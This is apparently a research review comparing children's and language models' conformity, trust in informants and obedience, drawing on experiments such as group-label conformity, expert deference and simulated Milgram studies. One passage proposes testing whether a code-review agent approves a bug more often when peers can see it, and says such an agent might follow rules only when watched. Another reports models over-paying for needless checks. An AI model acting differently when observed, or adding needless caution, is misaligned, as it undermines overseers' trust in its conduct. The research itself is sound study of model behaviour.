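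Haun and Tomasello note that other research suggests children only begin to manage their reputation deliberately at about eight. The four-year-olds may just have remembered that disagreeing with everyone else leads to trouble, and that saying what everybody says avoids it. In *Children conform to the behavior of peers* (2014), Haun, Rekers and Tomasello found similar conformity in two-year-olds. Children who had worked out their own way of solving a problem switched to their peers' way about half the time, while chimpanzees and orangutans almost never did. In a follow-up, the children switched much more often when their peers were still there.

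Conformity of this kind does not by itself give a child a value. In Alexander's example of the child punished for stealing, a child who cared only about disapproval would learn not to steal in front of people. But disapproval, unlike mere evidence about what other people think, does give the child a reason to keep the rule.

### A vote with no right answer

It is hard to test whether language models react to an audience using factual questions, because the other participants might know better. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* therefore uses a question with no right answer. The prompt describes a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. It tells the model that it privately prefers, say, the apple, and that a few of the others have said they prefer the banana. The model then votes, either by secret ballot or by a named ballot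 that shows everyone who voted for what. Nothing else differs between the two versions, and the researchers count the extra votes for the banana under the named ballot as normative conformity.

With four peers, four of the six models conformed more under the named ballot; GPT-5.1 and the small Llama 3.1 8B did not. Five of the six conformed more when the prompt said the vote would count in the model's performance review than when it said the vote would not count. These included GPT-5.1, whose conformity rose substantially. Four models conformed more with regular teammates they would keep working with than with strangers they would never meet again. Llama 3.1 70B could not conform more, because it already voted with the others every time under the named ballot. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of these changes, or to being told that the others had inspected the room.

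Of these comparisons, the one between a named and a secret ballot best isolates the effect of being observed. A considerate voter might choose the banana because other people want it, but would do so in either ballot. The version with regular teammates raises the social stakes but also adds another reason to conform, because someone who has worked with these people before may know that their judgement is good and follow them whether or not they are watching.

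The researchers repeated each version 120 times, but they ran five of the six models with almost no randomness in the choice of words. The repetitions therefore mostly show the same response to the same short prompt about fruit.

They also varied the speaker's standing. In one version, the prompt included a record of earlier meetings in which the others had supported a certain speaker, and four of the six models followed that speaker more than a speaker with no such record. In another, the model heard from a stranger whose shirt was the same colour as the popular speaker's. Three models followed this stranger more than a stranger in a different colour, one followed him less, and two never followed either. These results are too mixed to show much, but a meaningless mark of belonging may matter.

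If yielding to social pressure and learning from informed people are separate processes, they might look different inside a model. The researchers checked this in Llama 3.1 70B. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. They recorded the state just before the model voted, with and without the named ballot, and subtracted one from the other:

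difference vector = state with named ballot − state with secret ballot

They did the same with a prompt in which the peers had inspected the room and one in which they had not. Each difference vector shows the direction in which a change to the prompt moved the model's state. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Up to about layer 25 the cosine was below zero, so the two changes moved the state in different directions. It rose steeply in the last five layers, which the researchers attribute to the shared final step of producing a vote.

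Either two separate processes or a single one could produce this result. The first pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots, and the second in a sentence about wall colour and lighting. Early layers largely reflect the wording of the text, so two unrelated changes of wording could easily produce different directions there, even if both changes led to conformity through the same process. The vectors also compare prompts, not a model that conformed with one that did not. A stronger test would use many wordings of each condition, check that the direction stays the same, and then add it to the model's state to see whether the votes change. The researchers describe their analysis as ongoing.

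### Blue group, Green group

People care more about some people's approval than others'. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) added group membership to Asch's conformity experiment. Subjects publicly gave the majority's obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, but only 8% of the time when it belonged to another. In Asch's first report, from 1951, which did not divide people into groups, the rate was about 32%. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) reviews research on one explanation, that people who see themselves as members of a group take its views as a guide to their own.

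*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports a similar experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion weights. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn with rows of equals signs. The researchers scored only questions that a model had first answered correctly on its own. Seven participants then all gave the same wrong answer. The prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled each answer with that participant's group. The experiment used three pairs of groups: Blue and Green, with the colours left unexplained; AI assistants and people; and the model's own family and GPT models.

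Without any labels, the models gave the majority's wrong answer on 13.3% of the questions. With labels, the rates were as follows.

| Division | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and people | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| People, in the experiment by Abrams and colleagues | 58% | 8% |

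The majority's group changed conformity rates in the same direction in models as in people, but by different amounts. A majority from the subject's own group nearly doubled the rate in people but raised it by only a quarter in the models. A majority from another group cut the rate by three quarters in people. In the models, it cut the rate by less than half on average, but by two thirds when the groups were Blue and Green. The rise when the majority came from the model's own family and the fall when the majority was human could both be due to chance. One small Llama model lowered the own-group figures, because it conformed on 40.8% of questions without labels and less often with every label.

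The colours had the largest effect of any division, though they give no indication of who is likely to be right. Swapping them gave nearly the same results. People react to arbitrary divisions too, and will favour a group an experimenter has assigned them to because of, for example, their taste in abstract painters.

It is less clear why the models did not discount human majorities. Post-training may teach them to give weight to what people say. Or the models may already have treated the unlabelled participants in the baseline as people, since most study participants are, in which case the label "human participant" added nothing. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't require the models to give extra weight to humans.

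The models differed most from people when one participant gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, a single truthful partner had cut errors by about three quarters. In the models, without group labels, the conformity rate was 14.1% with such a partner and 13.3% without. Five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion weights or fewer, conformed more when they had a partner, while the four largest conformed slightly less. As the researchers added truthful partners, the smaller models' conformity changed little until three or four of the seven participants were truthful, and then it fell sharply. These models behaved as if they were counting votes, whereas a single dissenter may have been enough to show one of Asch's subjects that dissent was possible.

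With group labels, a truthful partner could increase conformity. When the wrong majority came from the models' own group and the partner from the other group, the models conformed on 21.4% of questions, up from 16.7% without a partner. When the majority came from the other group and the partner from the models' own, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. A partner from the majority's group made no clear difference.

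This is hard to explain as sound inference, because an extra vote for the right answer should not make the wrong one more attractive. A likely reason is that one Green participant among six Blue ones makes the division conspicuous, whereas the label hardly stands out when all seven are Blue. Labels describing the participants as audited or trained for safety had an even larger effect than the colours, though that has as much to do with trust as with belonging.

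In all of these tests the models had to answer with a single letter. When the researchers asked them to reason first, conformity without labels fell to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% with a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% with one from another group, and neither rate still differed clearly from 6.7%, though small differences remained for Blue and Green. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than the models tested and usually reason before they answer, so group labels may affect them less. But a model's written reasoning often leaves out the cues that influenced its answer, so a label could affect the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

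### Norms that nobody believes in

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for when a group keeps up a norm that most of its members reject, because they all think the others support it. In a well-known example, many college students are uncomfortable with the drinking on campus but overestimate how comfortable everyone else is. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to reproduce this with 20 agents at a time, all running on the same model under different names.

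Each of the 100 scenarios concerned a policy, such as a homeowners' association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy privately and made the other four sincere supporters. An opponent's prompt also described signs that most neighbours were in favour, and told the agent to share its thoughts while fitting in. The agents first gave their honest opinions in private, then held two rounds of discussion in which each speaker saw everything said so far. YS then inserted a message from a dissenter who had serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same, and the discussion continued for two more rounds.

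In the first discussion, the share of opponents who did not speak against the policy ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 90%. More capable models were neither more nor less conformist. The dissenter usually had little effect on open opposition, which rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's discussions, but in only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and none of Kimi-K2.7's.

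The dissenter's wording mattered for some models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of discussions with such a rise went from 9% to 47% when the dissenter mentioned having spoken privately to several people who agreed. The share was 36% when the dissenter instead cited an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy, even though the poll was stronger evidence. For GPT-4o, the poll worked worse than the original message. YS cites studies in which telling people what others privately thought quickly changed their behaviour.

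The high rates are less surprising given that the agents were told to fit in. The automatic scoring also counted neutral statements as conforming, though human raters who checked GPT-4o-mini's discussions found even more conformity. To see how much the prompt contributed, YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the description of what others seemed to think. Llama 3.3 70B's rate then fell from 92% to 52%, Kimi-K2.7's stayed above 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 79% to 89%.

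YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction, not the instructions. The experiment does not establish this, because the shortened prompt still presented the agent's opinion as a private belief, which is itself a hint to keep quiet about it. The gap between private and public opinion also means less here than it did for the four-year-olds, because an agent that opposes leaf-blower rules in private is repeating its prompt, while a child who points silently at the right animal is showing what they saw.

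The agents' guesses about one another are more informative. After the discussion, agents who opposed the policy privately estimated what share of the group opposed it. The true share was 80%, but GPT-4o-mini's agents guessed 66% on average, GPT-4o's 49% and Kimi-K2.7's 42%. The models that conformed more also misjudged the group more. However, their prompts had encouraged this mistake by describing the other agents as supportive of the policy.

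### What a model could lose by dissenting

A four-year-old who contradicts three classmates may have to deal with their disapproval afterwards. The model in the fruit vote has no job and no future with its teammates, the performance review will never happen, and the exchange ends once it votes. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a measuring instrument can change a person's judgement, but that one could hardly call its influence normative, since it expects nothing of anyone. In the fruit vote, the machine is the one that yields, and it is just as unclear what "avoiding disapproval" means for it.

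The model may have learned a social response without the motive behind it. Human writing is full of people who agree with the boss in meetings and trust their own side, and training on it may leave a habit that any sign of an audience or a group can trigger. *LLMs Trust Their Own* favours this account. It describes the bias as a trace of an evolved motive that the model itself lacks, and suggests that this may be why the effects are smaller than in people and why reasoning can suppress them. The cautious explanation of the four-year-olds' behaviour is similar, since it requires only that they have learned that agreeing avoids trouble, not that they care about their reputation, though they would have learned this from experiencing trouble rather than from text.

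People's ratings during post-training give an assistant something like a history of approval, but for pleasing the user, not the other participants. A general eagerness to please would also not explain why the models followed a Green majority less often than an unlabelled one.

The other possibility is that the model continues the story in the prompt. If an employee's colleagues all want the banana and the vote will count in a performance review, the likely next line is that the employee votes for the banana. Writers seldom mention a performance review unless it is going to matter. Similarly, someone who divides participants into Blue and Green groups presumably means the division to matter. If the model is predicting what a person in that position would do, a prompt about a famously stubborn employee should produce a different vote. The leaf-blower discussions fit this explanation best,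 since the prompts included the characters' names, opinions and wish to fit in.

The experiments with group labels fit this explanation less well. The models had to give the correct answer to questions they had already answered correctly, and two of the three group divisions described the model accurately. But the invented colours had the largest effect, and the prompts still described a study with other participants, much like many published accounts of Asch's experiment.

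The two accounts make different predictions about a model at work. Suppose an agent is reviewing changes to a real program and can see that three earlier reviewers have approved a change with an obvious bug. In half the cases the other reviewers will see the agent's comment, and in the other half only the user will see it. Nothing in the prompt refers to a study, a performance review or anyone's feelings. If the agent approved the bug more often when the other reviewers could see its comment, the prompt would contain little of a story that could explain the difference, although the model might still be playing an agreeable colleague. The result would matter to developers because an agent that behaved this way might also follow other rules only when someone was watching.

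## Trusting experts and informants with a good record

The girl who heard her uncle call a sheep a goat has no majority to follow when he and her grandmother next disagree about an animal, so she has to choose between them. She might side with her grandmother because her grandmother is a vet, which is a reaction to a label, or because her grandmother has always named animals correctly, which requires keeping track of a record. She might also suspect that her uncle is teasing her, which is a judgement about his motives. These are all forms of selective trust, but they require different abilities, and language models manage some of them more reliably than others.

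### How children choose an informant

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran the experiment that most later studies adapt. Three- and four-year-olds met one person who named things correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Both people then offered names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which speaker was reliable believed that speaker about the new words, while the others chose indiscriminately.

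Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often each speaker was right. About 20 children of each age watched films in which two women in differently coloured shirts named four familiar objects, such as a ball and a shoe. The women then gave different invented names to things like a sprinkler head, and the children said which name they thought was correct. They sided with the more accurate woman at these rates:

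| Familiar objects named correctly, out of four | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 | 50% | 80% |

For a learner with no prior opinion of the two women, a record of four against one is exactly as informative as three against none. If every level of reliability is equally likely at the start, then after k correct names out of four the chance that a woman's next name is right is

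p = (k + 1) / 6

When the women disagree and one of them must be right, the odds in favour of the more accurate woman are her p/(1 − p) divided by the other woman's, where p is each woman's probability of being right. These odds are 10 to 1 for both records, yet the three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in one case and chose at random in the other.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made even one mistake. By this rule, neither woman is trustworthy if both have made mistakes, and some of the children did object that both were "not very good". The rule is harsh, but it may suit a child who has never heard an adult get the word "ball" wrong by accident. Four-year-olds seem to compare how often each person errs. In a second experiment, they believed a woman who had named three objects correctly over a woman who had named one correctly, but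 they were no more likely to choose her when asked whom they would like to consult.

Children do not seem to need much insight into other minds to keep such a record. The researchers also showed the children a crayon box with candles inside and asked what someone who had not opened it would expect to find. Children who got every question of this kind wrong still preferred the accurate woman, as long as she had made no mistakes.

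Accuracy has only a slight advantage over social cues when children decide whom to trust. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) analysed 63 papers on word learning, covering 6,525 children. When the speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, children accepted the better speaker's word 67% of the time on average. When they differed only in social cues, such as accent, looks, age, group or the number of people who agreed with them, children accepted the favoured speaker's word 62% of the time. The figure was 77% when both kinds of cue favoured the same speaker. When the cues conflicted, children accepted the more accurate speaker's word only 55% of the time, though few studies had tested this.

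Children tend to choose whichever of two equally accurate speakers is more like themselves. *Development of strategic social information seeking*, a review of such studies, gives a native accent and the child's own gender as examples. But children can also consider what a person knows. According to Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), three-year-olds who had met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at mending them took each problem to the right person.

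Nearly all of this evidence concerns words. Words are conventions, so someone who calls a ball a shoe breaks a local rule as well as saying something false. A child who ignores such a speaker is therefore also choosing whose usage to adopt, which makes the experiments more relevant to learning values than they may appear.

### What the word "expert" does

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how the label given to a group of advisers affects a model's answers, while changing little else. Four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. BoolQ asks about a short passage, StrategyQA asks general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. Bajaj and Tiganj added a sentence in which the user said they had asked one, three, five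 or nine friends, domain experts or other language models, and that all had given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, at random. Because one sentence reported the whole group's answer, the prompt contained no run of identical replies for the models to continue.

With nine advisers, the models gave the recommended wrong answer at these rates:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
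|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had no more influence than other language models, with rates within two percentage points of theirs on every collection.

Without advice, the models already got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, so advice from nine other language models added only about five percentage points of error, while advice from nine experts added about 25. The expert label also had roughly as much effect on moral questions as on factual ones, although the prompt didn't specify who might count as a domain expert on morality.

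In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave the tested models opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their own answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the collection. When the person was a friend, they moved towards the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases and otherwise sided with the other language model. This is consistent with the experiments with group labels, where AI peers also had more influence.

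Was this too much deference? The advice was no better than a coin toss, but the models had no way to find that out, because each question came in a separate prompt and nobody told them which answers were right. In most human writing, experts know more than friends do about their subject. Llama 3.3 70B also provides a rough estimate of how reliable the model took each group to be. On BoolQ, nine experts backing a wrong answer raised its log-odds by 7.97 on average, compared with 3.70 for nine other language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If nine advisers judge independently and each is right with probability r, their agreement should raise the log-odds by

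9 × ln(r / (1 − r))

Solving for r gives 71% for experts, 60% for other language models and 56% for friends. None of these figures is unreasonably high. The weak points are assuming that the nine experts judged independently and accepting the user's claim that they exist, especially when the prompt included the passage with the answer.

Preschoolers also respond to labels, but an informant's record can matter more to them. Sobel and Finiasz describe an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which preschoolers believed an adult over a child when they knew nothing else about either. Once the adult had misnamed familiar objects and the child had named them correctly, the preschoolers could disregard the adult's age. Bajaj and Tiganj gave their experts no record, so their results cannot show whether a model would do the same. A direct test would present the model with an expert who had been right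 in 10 of 20 earlier cases and a friend who had been right in 18.

A speaker's title also carries different weight depending on what the speaker says. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models rated the credibility of grand but empty New Age statements, such as one about the cosmos as a meeting point of faith and empathy, each attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier survey by Hoogeveen and colleagues across 24 countries had found the physicist more credible. The 301 participants Guan took from that survey gave the physicist an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of these participants, which made twelve sets of ratings. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten and tied with the physicist in the other two.

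Guan then rewrote the statements with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left them just as meaningless. Now ten of the twelve sets favoured the physicist, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. So the models were matching speakers to subjects, whereas people had deferred to science even on spiritual matters. Three-year-olds also match people to subjects when they take a broken toy to the toy mender. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind, and some models' ratings were extremely rigid. When Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B answered as themselves, they gave the physicist's New Age statements the lowest possible rating every time.

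In Guan's second study, models played survey participants who believed in something scientific or religious without knowing how it worked, and then heard a trusted expert call it a mystery. The original participants lost confidence in both kinds of belief, by 1.13 points for science and 0.61 for religion. The models started with about the same confidence as the people they were playing, but lost 1.01 to 1.58 points for science and almost none for religion. Evidently, a model can reproduce what a group of people believes and still respond differently to an expert.

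### Keeping a record and using it

Guan's third study removed the titles. Each prompt described Harrow, an invented river village where Oren and Teo forecast the river's level every week. A log set twenty weeks of forecasts beside what actually happened. One of the two was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is what guessing would produce. The model then rated how likely a claim was to be true, from 0 to 100, when one of them, the other or nobody endorsed it. The measure was

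D = rating when the better forecaster endorses the claim − rating when the worse one does

Some of the claims were new river forecasts. Others explained an event in the village, such as a fever that returned every summer, by either a hidden natural cause (goat pens on the east bank) or a spiritual one (spirits of the burial ground). In another version, the model answered as a lifelong villager in a world where people believe that spirits exist. The values of D were as follows.

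| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spirits | Natural causes, as a villager | Spirits, as a villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

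All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. Even the better forecaster had been wrong twice, so the models were not following the three-year-olds' rule of distrusting anyone who makes a mistake. In this they resembled four-year-olds, who compare how often people are right.

Five of the six also gave the better forecaster more credit on hidden natural causes, but hardly any more on spirits. This may be because they rated the spiritual claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them, and an endorsement can hardly raise the rating of a claim the model considers almost impossible. The villager version tests this explanation, because it raised those ratings to between 26 and 63. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between natural causes and spirits then vanished, so disbelief in spirits probably explains its earlier result. For both Claude models and GPT-5, most of the gap remained, which suggests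 that they considered skill with rivers irrelevant to spirits. The models may also have been answering as they imagined a villager would, and all but Sonnet 4.5 gave only one answer to each prompt in this version.

The better forecaster's explanation of his success also affected the results. In some prompts he read a marked post in the water, and in others he said that a river spirit told him what to expect. The log was the same, but mentioning the spirit lowered D for natural causes in every model, by about 5 to 18 points. Nor did it lead the models to treat him as an authority on spirits, except for Sonnet 4.5 in the villager version, where D for spirits rose from 3 to 14. Guan compares this with research in which children gave less credit to people who were right only with help, and generalized more widely from one failure than from one success. The Harrow study tested no people, so it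 cannot show whether they would separate natural from spiritual matters as the models did.

The log in Harrow showed the models who had been right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves. The children in the naming experiments had to judge it from what they already knew, as did the BenchForm models that came to trust or doubt their peers. Models can therefore build up a record of who has been right as well as read one. In both Harrow and BenchForm the record was in the prompt, so neither shows whether a model learns more from reliable sources during training.

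Knowing who is reliable is useful only if the learner acts sensibly on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with partners who sometimes fail. At each of three stages, the model decides whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work, help the partner or take some other precaution. The prompts give the cost of every action and failure and explain how the partners' performance arises, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

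GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Their errors seldom came from ignoring what a partner had done. In all 36 pairs of cases that differed mainly in the partner's history, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their decision as they should have. But Sonnet 5 made the best choice in both cases in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one pair, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and to switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

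The models also checked their partners too much. A check is worth buying only if

expected cost without the check − expected cost once its result is known > price of the check

In one scenario, checking cost 0.30 and would have lowered later costs by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid for the check. Across 32 scenarios where checking was a waste, Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. This caution may look like good judgement to a user who sees only that the model is careful about whom it trusts.

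Because the prompts supply the rules and costs, these errors may reflect weak planning more than misplaced trust. To tell the two apart, Chu and Huang gave the models, in 24 of the scenarios, the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to each partner's state. This hardly helped. GPT-6 Luna, for example, corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

### Motives

A well-informed person with a good record may still have a reason to mislead. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with a game in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player has a harder picture, and either receives advice from the first or secretly sees the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their estimates more in response to the secretly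 seen answer than to the advice, as people do. They also changed their estimates more when the two players shared the reward than when the players competed for it.

For a second experiment, the researchers borrowed a mathematical account of how a listener should treat a recommendation from someone with mixed motives. The speaker cares about

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

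where λ is 1 for a perfectly unselfish speaker and 0 for a purely selfish one. The higher the joint reward, the likelier the recommendation. Suppose a product is worth either +1 or −1 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller gains 1 from any sale. If λ is 0.8, the joint reward is 1 for selling a good product and −0.6 for selling a bad one, so the seller will mostly recommend good ones. If λ is 0.3, the rewards are 1 and 0.4, and the seller will happily recommend either. With a moderate setting for how closely the seller follows these rewards, a recommendation should raise the buyer's confidence that the product is good from 50% to 79% when λ is 0.8, but only to 56% when it is 0.3.

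The researchers gave the models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from a stranger, a neighbour, a friend and a lover, each of whom stood to gain $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they trusted each speaker, how strong each incentive was and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers checked whether the rating of the option followed from the other two ratings as the formula requires. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. These four models' ratings also closely matched people's judgements. Three small models and early reasoning models did much worse, especially DeepSeek-R1, at 0.33.

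Then Wu and colleagues gave three of the better models transcripts of 300 real advertisements from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2, and some were close to zero. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product raised the correlation for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. Shorter transcripts also gave better results.

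The models could evidently allow for exaggeration by a paid speaker, but they did so much less consistently when nothing in the prompt drew attention to it. A disposition to discount paid speakers should appear without a reminder. Part of the drop in correlation may come from the material. Every advertisement was paid, so the incentives probably varied less than they would across a range of $0 to $1,000, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations. The transcripts also contain information about the product, which can reasonably affect a rating but is not included in the formula. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

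Young children are not especially alert to deceit. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an experimenter tell three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. The children kept believing her after she had misled them, whereas children who saw her put an arrow on the wrong place soon learned to look in the other one. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds believed or doubted robots and voice assistants according to their past accuracy, but generally kept trusting people who had been wrong. In both studies the children had no second speaker to turn to. A model that discounts a salesman's praise in a simple story therefore does something three-year-olds may not yet do. If models' biases are to replace the ones children are born with, reproducing this kind of wariness is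 less important than reproducing children's attention to accuracy.

### Results that change with the format

When Turkish speakers report a past event, they have to signal how far they vouch for it. The verb ending -DI usually presents the event as something the speaker saw or is committed to, while -mIş is rather like adding "apparently". Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, used these endings to measure trust without asking about it. They gave 75 Turkish speakers unfinished sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Among answers that used one of the two endings, 68% had -DI after a trustworthy source and 52% after a doubtful one.

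Ten language models, most of them small, received 200 such sentences in three formats. They filled the gap freely, filled it with a verb in the past tense, or chose between two verbs that differed only in the ending. Gemma 3 27B used -DI more often after trustworthy sources in all three formats, by 10, 13 and 13 percentage points. But Orbita-v0.1 used it 14 points less often after trustworthy sources when it filled the gap freely, and 7 points more often when it chose between two verbs. A researcher who used only one format could therefore have concluded that Orbita-v0.1 shares the human tendency, or that it has the opposite one. In the free format, at least a third of every model's answers had neither ending. With two verbs to choose from, most of the models chose -DI more often after trustworthy sources, as people do, but none of the differences was statistically reliable after correction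 for the number of models tested.

Stronger models show similar gaps between formats. Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, the model could learn about a partner by paying for an audit. In the other, it could divide the work so that the partner's own results would be visible. Claude Sonnet 5 made the best first choice in all seven audit scenarios and in none of the others. In Wu and colleagues' circle game, models moved further towards the other player's answer when asked to reason step by step, usually more than 60% of the way, while people moved about a third of the way.

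Children's selective trust can also depend on how an experimenter measures it. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* cites research with the two-informant task in which the order of presentation, or a child's wish to be silly, could affect the child's choice. *Savvy or haphazard?* reports that, among 176 children aged three to six, performance on one test of selective learning was mostly unrelated to performance on the others. It is well established that children, on average, prefer accurate speakers, but an individual child may not have a single, general tendency to trust reliable people, so it would be unfair to require a model to have one before saying that it resembles a child.

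## Obeying an authority

Believing someone is different from obeying them, since people sometimes obey orders they think are silly and ignore advice they believe. The girl who trusts her grandmother about animals may also go to bed at eight because her grandmother tells her to. Her grandmother's record of telling sheep from goats is a reason to believe her about the next animal, but not a reason to go to bed when she says so.

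A child who only obeys a rule has not adopted it as a value. Suppose a father tells his son to share his toys with his sister, and the boy does. If the boy takes the toys back as soon as his father leaves the room or tells him he can stop sharing, he was sharing only because he was told to. If he keeps sharing, and later offers a biscuit to a visitor without being told to, he has at least partly adopted the rule. Obedience may have helped by getting him to try sharing, but it wasn't enough on its own to make him adopt the rule.

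### Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram published the best-known study of obedience in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University believing they would assist in research on memory. Each man was to act as a teacher and punish a learner's wrong answers with electric shocks. He sat at a panel of 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and an experimenter told him to move up one switch after every mistake. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a mistake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave one of a few set replies, such as telling him that the experiment required him to continue.

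Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts. People who predicted the result beforehand expected an average of 1.2% to do so. Milgram suggested that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". A review in Scientific American concludes that his findings still stand, and reports 20 replications around the world, some closer to the original than others. Even this experiment does not completely separate obedience from belief, because the experimenter had presented the shocks as harmless and some of the men may have believed him.

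### Simulated teachers

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first released in 2022) turned the experiment into a story for a version of GPT-3. A program narrated each step, including the voltage and the learner's behaviour, and the model wrote what the teacher did next. The model then classified whether the teacher in its sentence had given the shock and whether the teacher had ended the experiment. If the teacher did not give the shock, the program added the experimenter's next reply. The researchers ran the story with 100 different names for the teacher.

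In 75 of the 100 runs, the teacher continued to the end. That is higher than Milgram's 65%, but he had only 40 human participants, so the difference could be due to chance. The timing also matched Milgram's experiment, as 23 of the 25 teachers who quit did so after the learner had stopped answering. In one run the teacher, Ms. Wagner, pressed a red stop button that the model had made up.

The model had almost certainly read about Milgram, so the researchers wrote a new scenario. The subject now believes the study is about keeping sleepy drivers awake, and has to submerge a driver each time he drives dangerously. After the 20th submersion the driver stops driving and honks the horn, and after the 22nd he makes no sound. Again 75 of 100 simulated subjects carried on to the end, and the others tended to quit at those two points. The model can't have been reciting Milgram's text. But the new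 story has the same plot, with a scientist in charge and a victim who protests at the twentieth step, so a model that knew the original could still have followed its plot.

In both stories, the model predicted what Ms. Wagner would do, but nobody ordered the model itself to hurt anyone. The results therefore support only the weak form of the substitution claim, that a model can simulate a human tendency without having it.

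Later simulations cast doubt on how well models know what makes people obey. If they know this, changing a simulated character's personality should change its obedience as it would a person's. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, running each personality 50 times. Bègue and colleagues had found that agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks. In the simulations, conscientiousness made no significant difference, and agreeableness had the opposite effect. Very agreeable teachers quit earlier than teachers with no described personality, while very disagreeable ones rarely quit. With GPT-4o, all of the most agreeable teachers quit before the learner started pounding on the wall.

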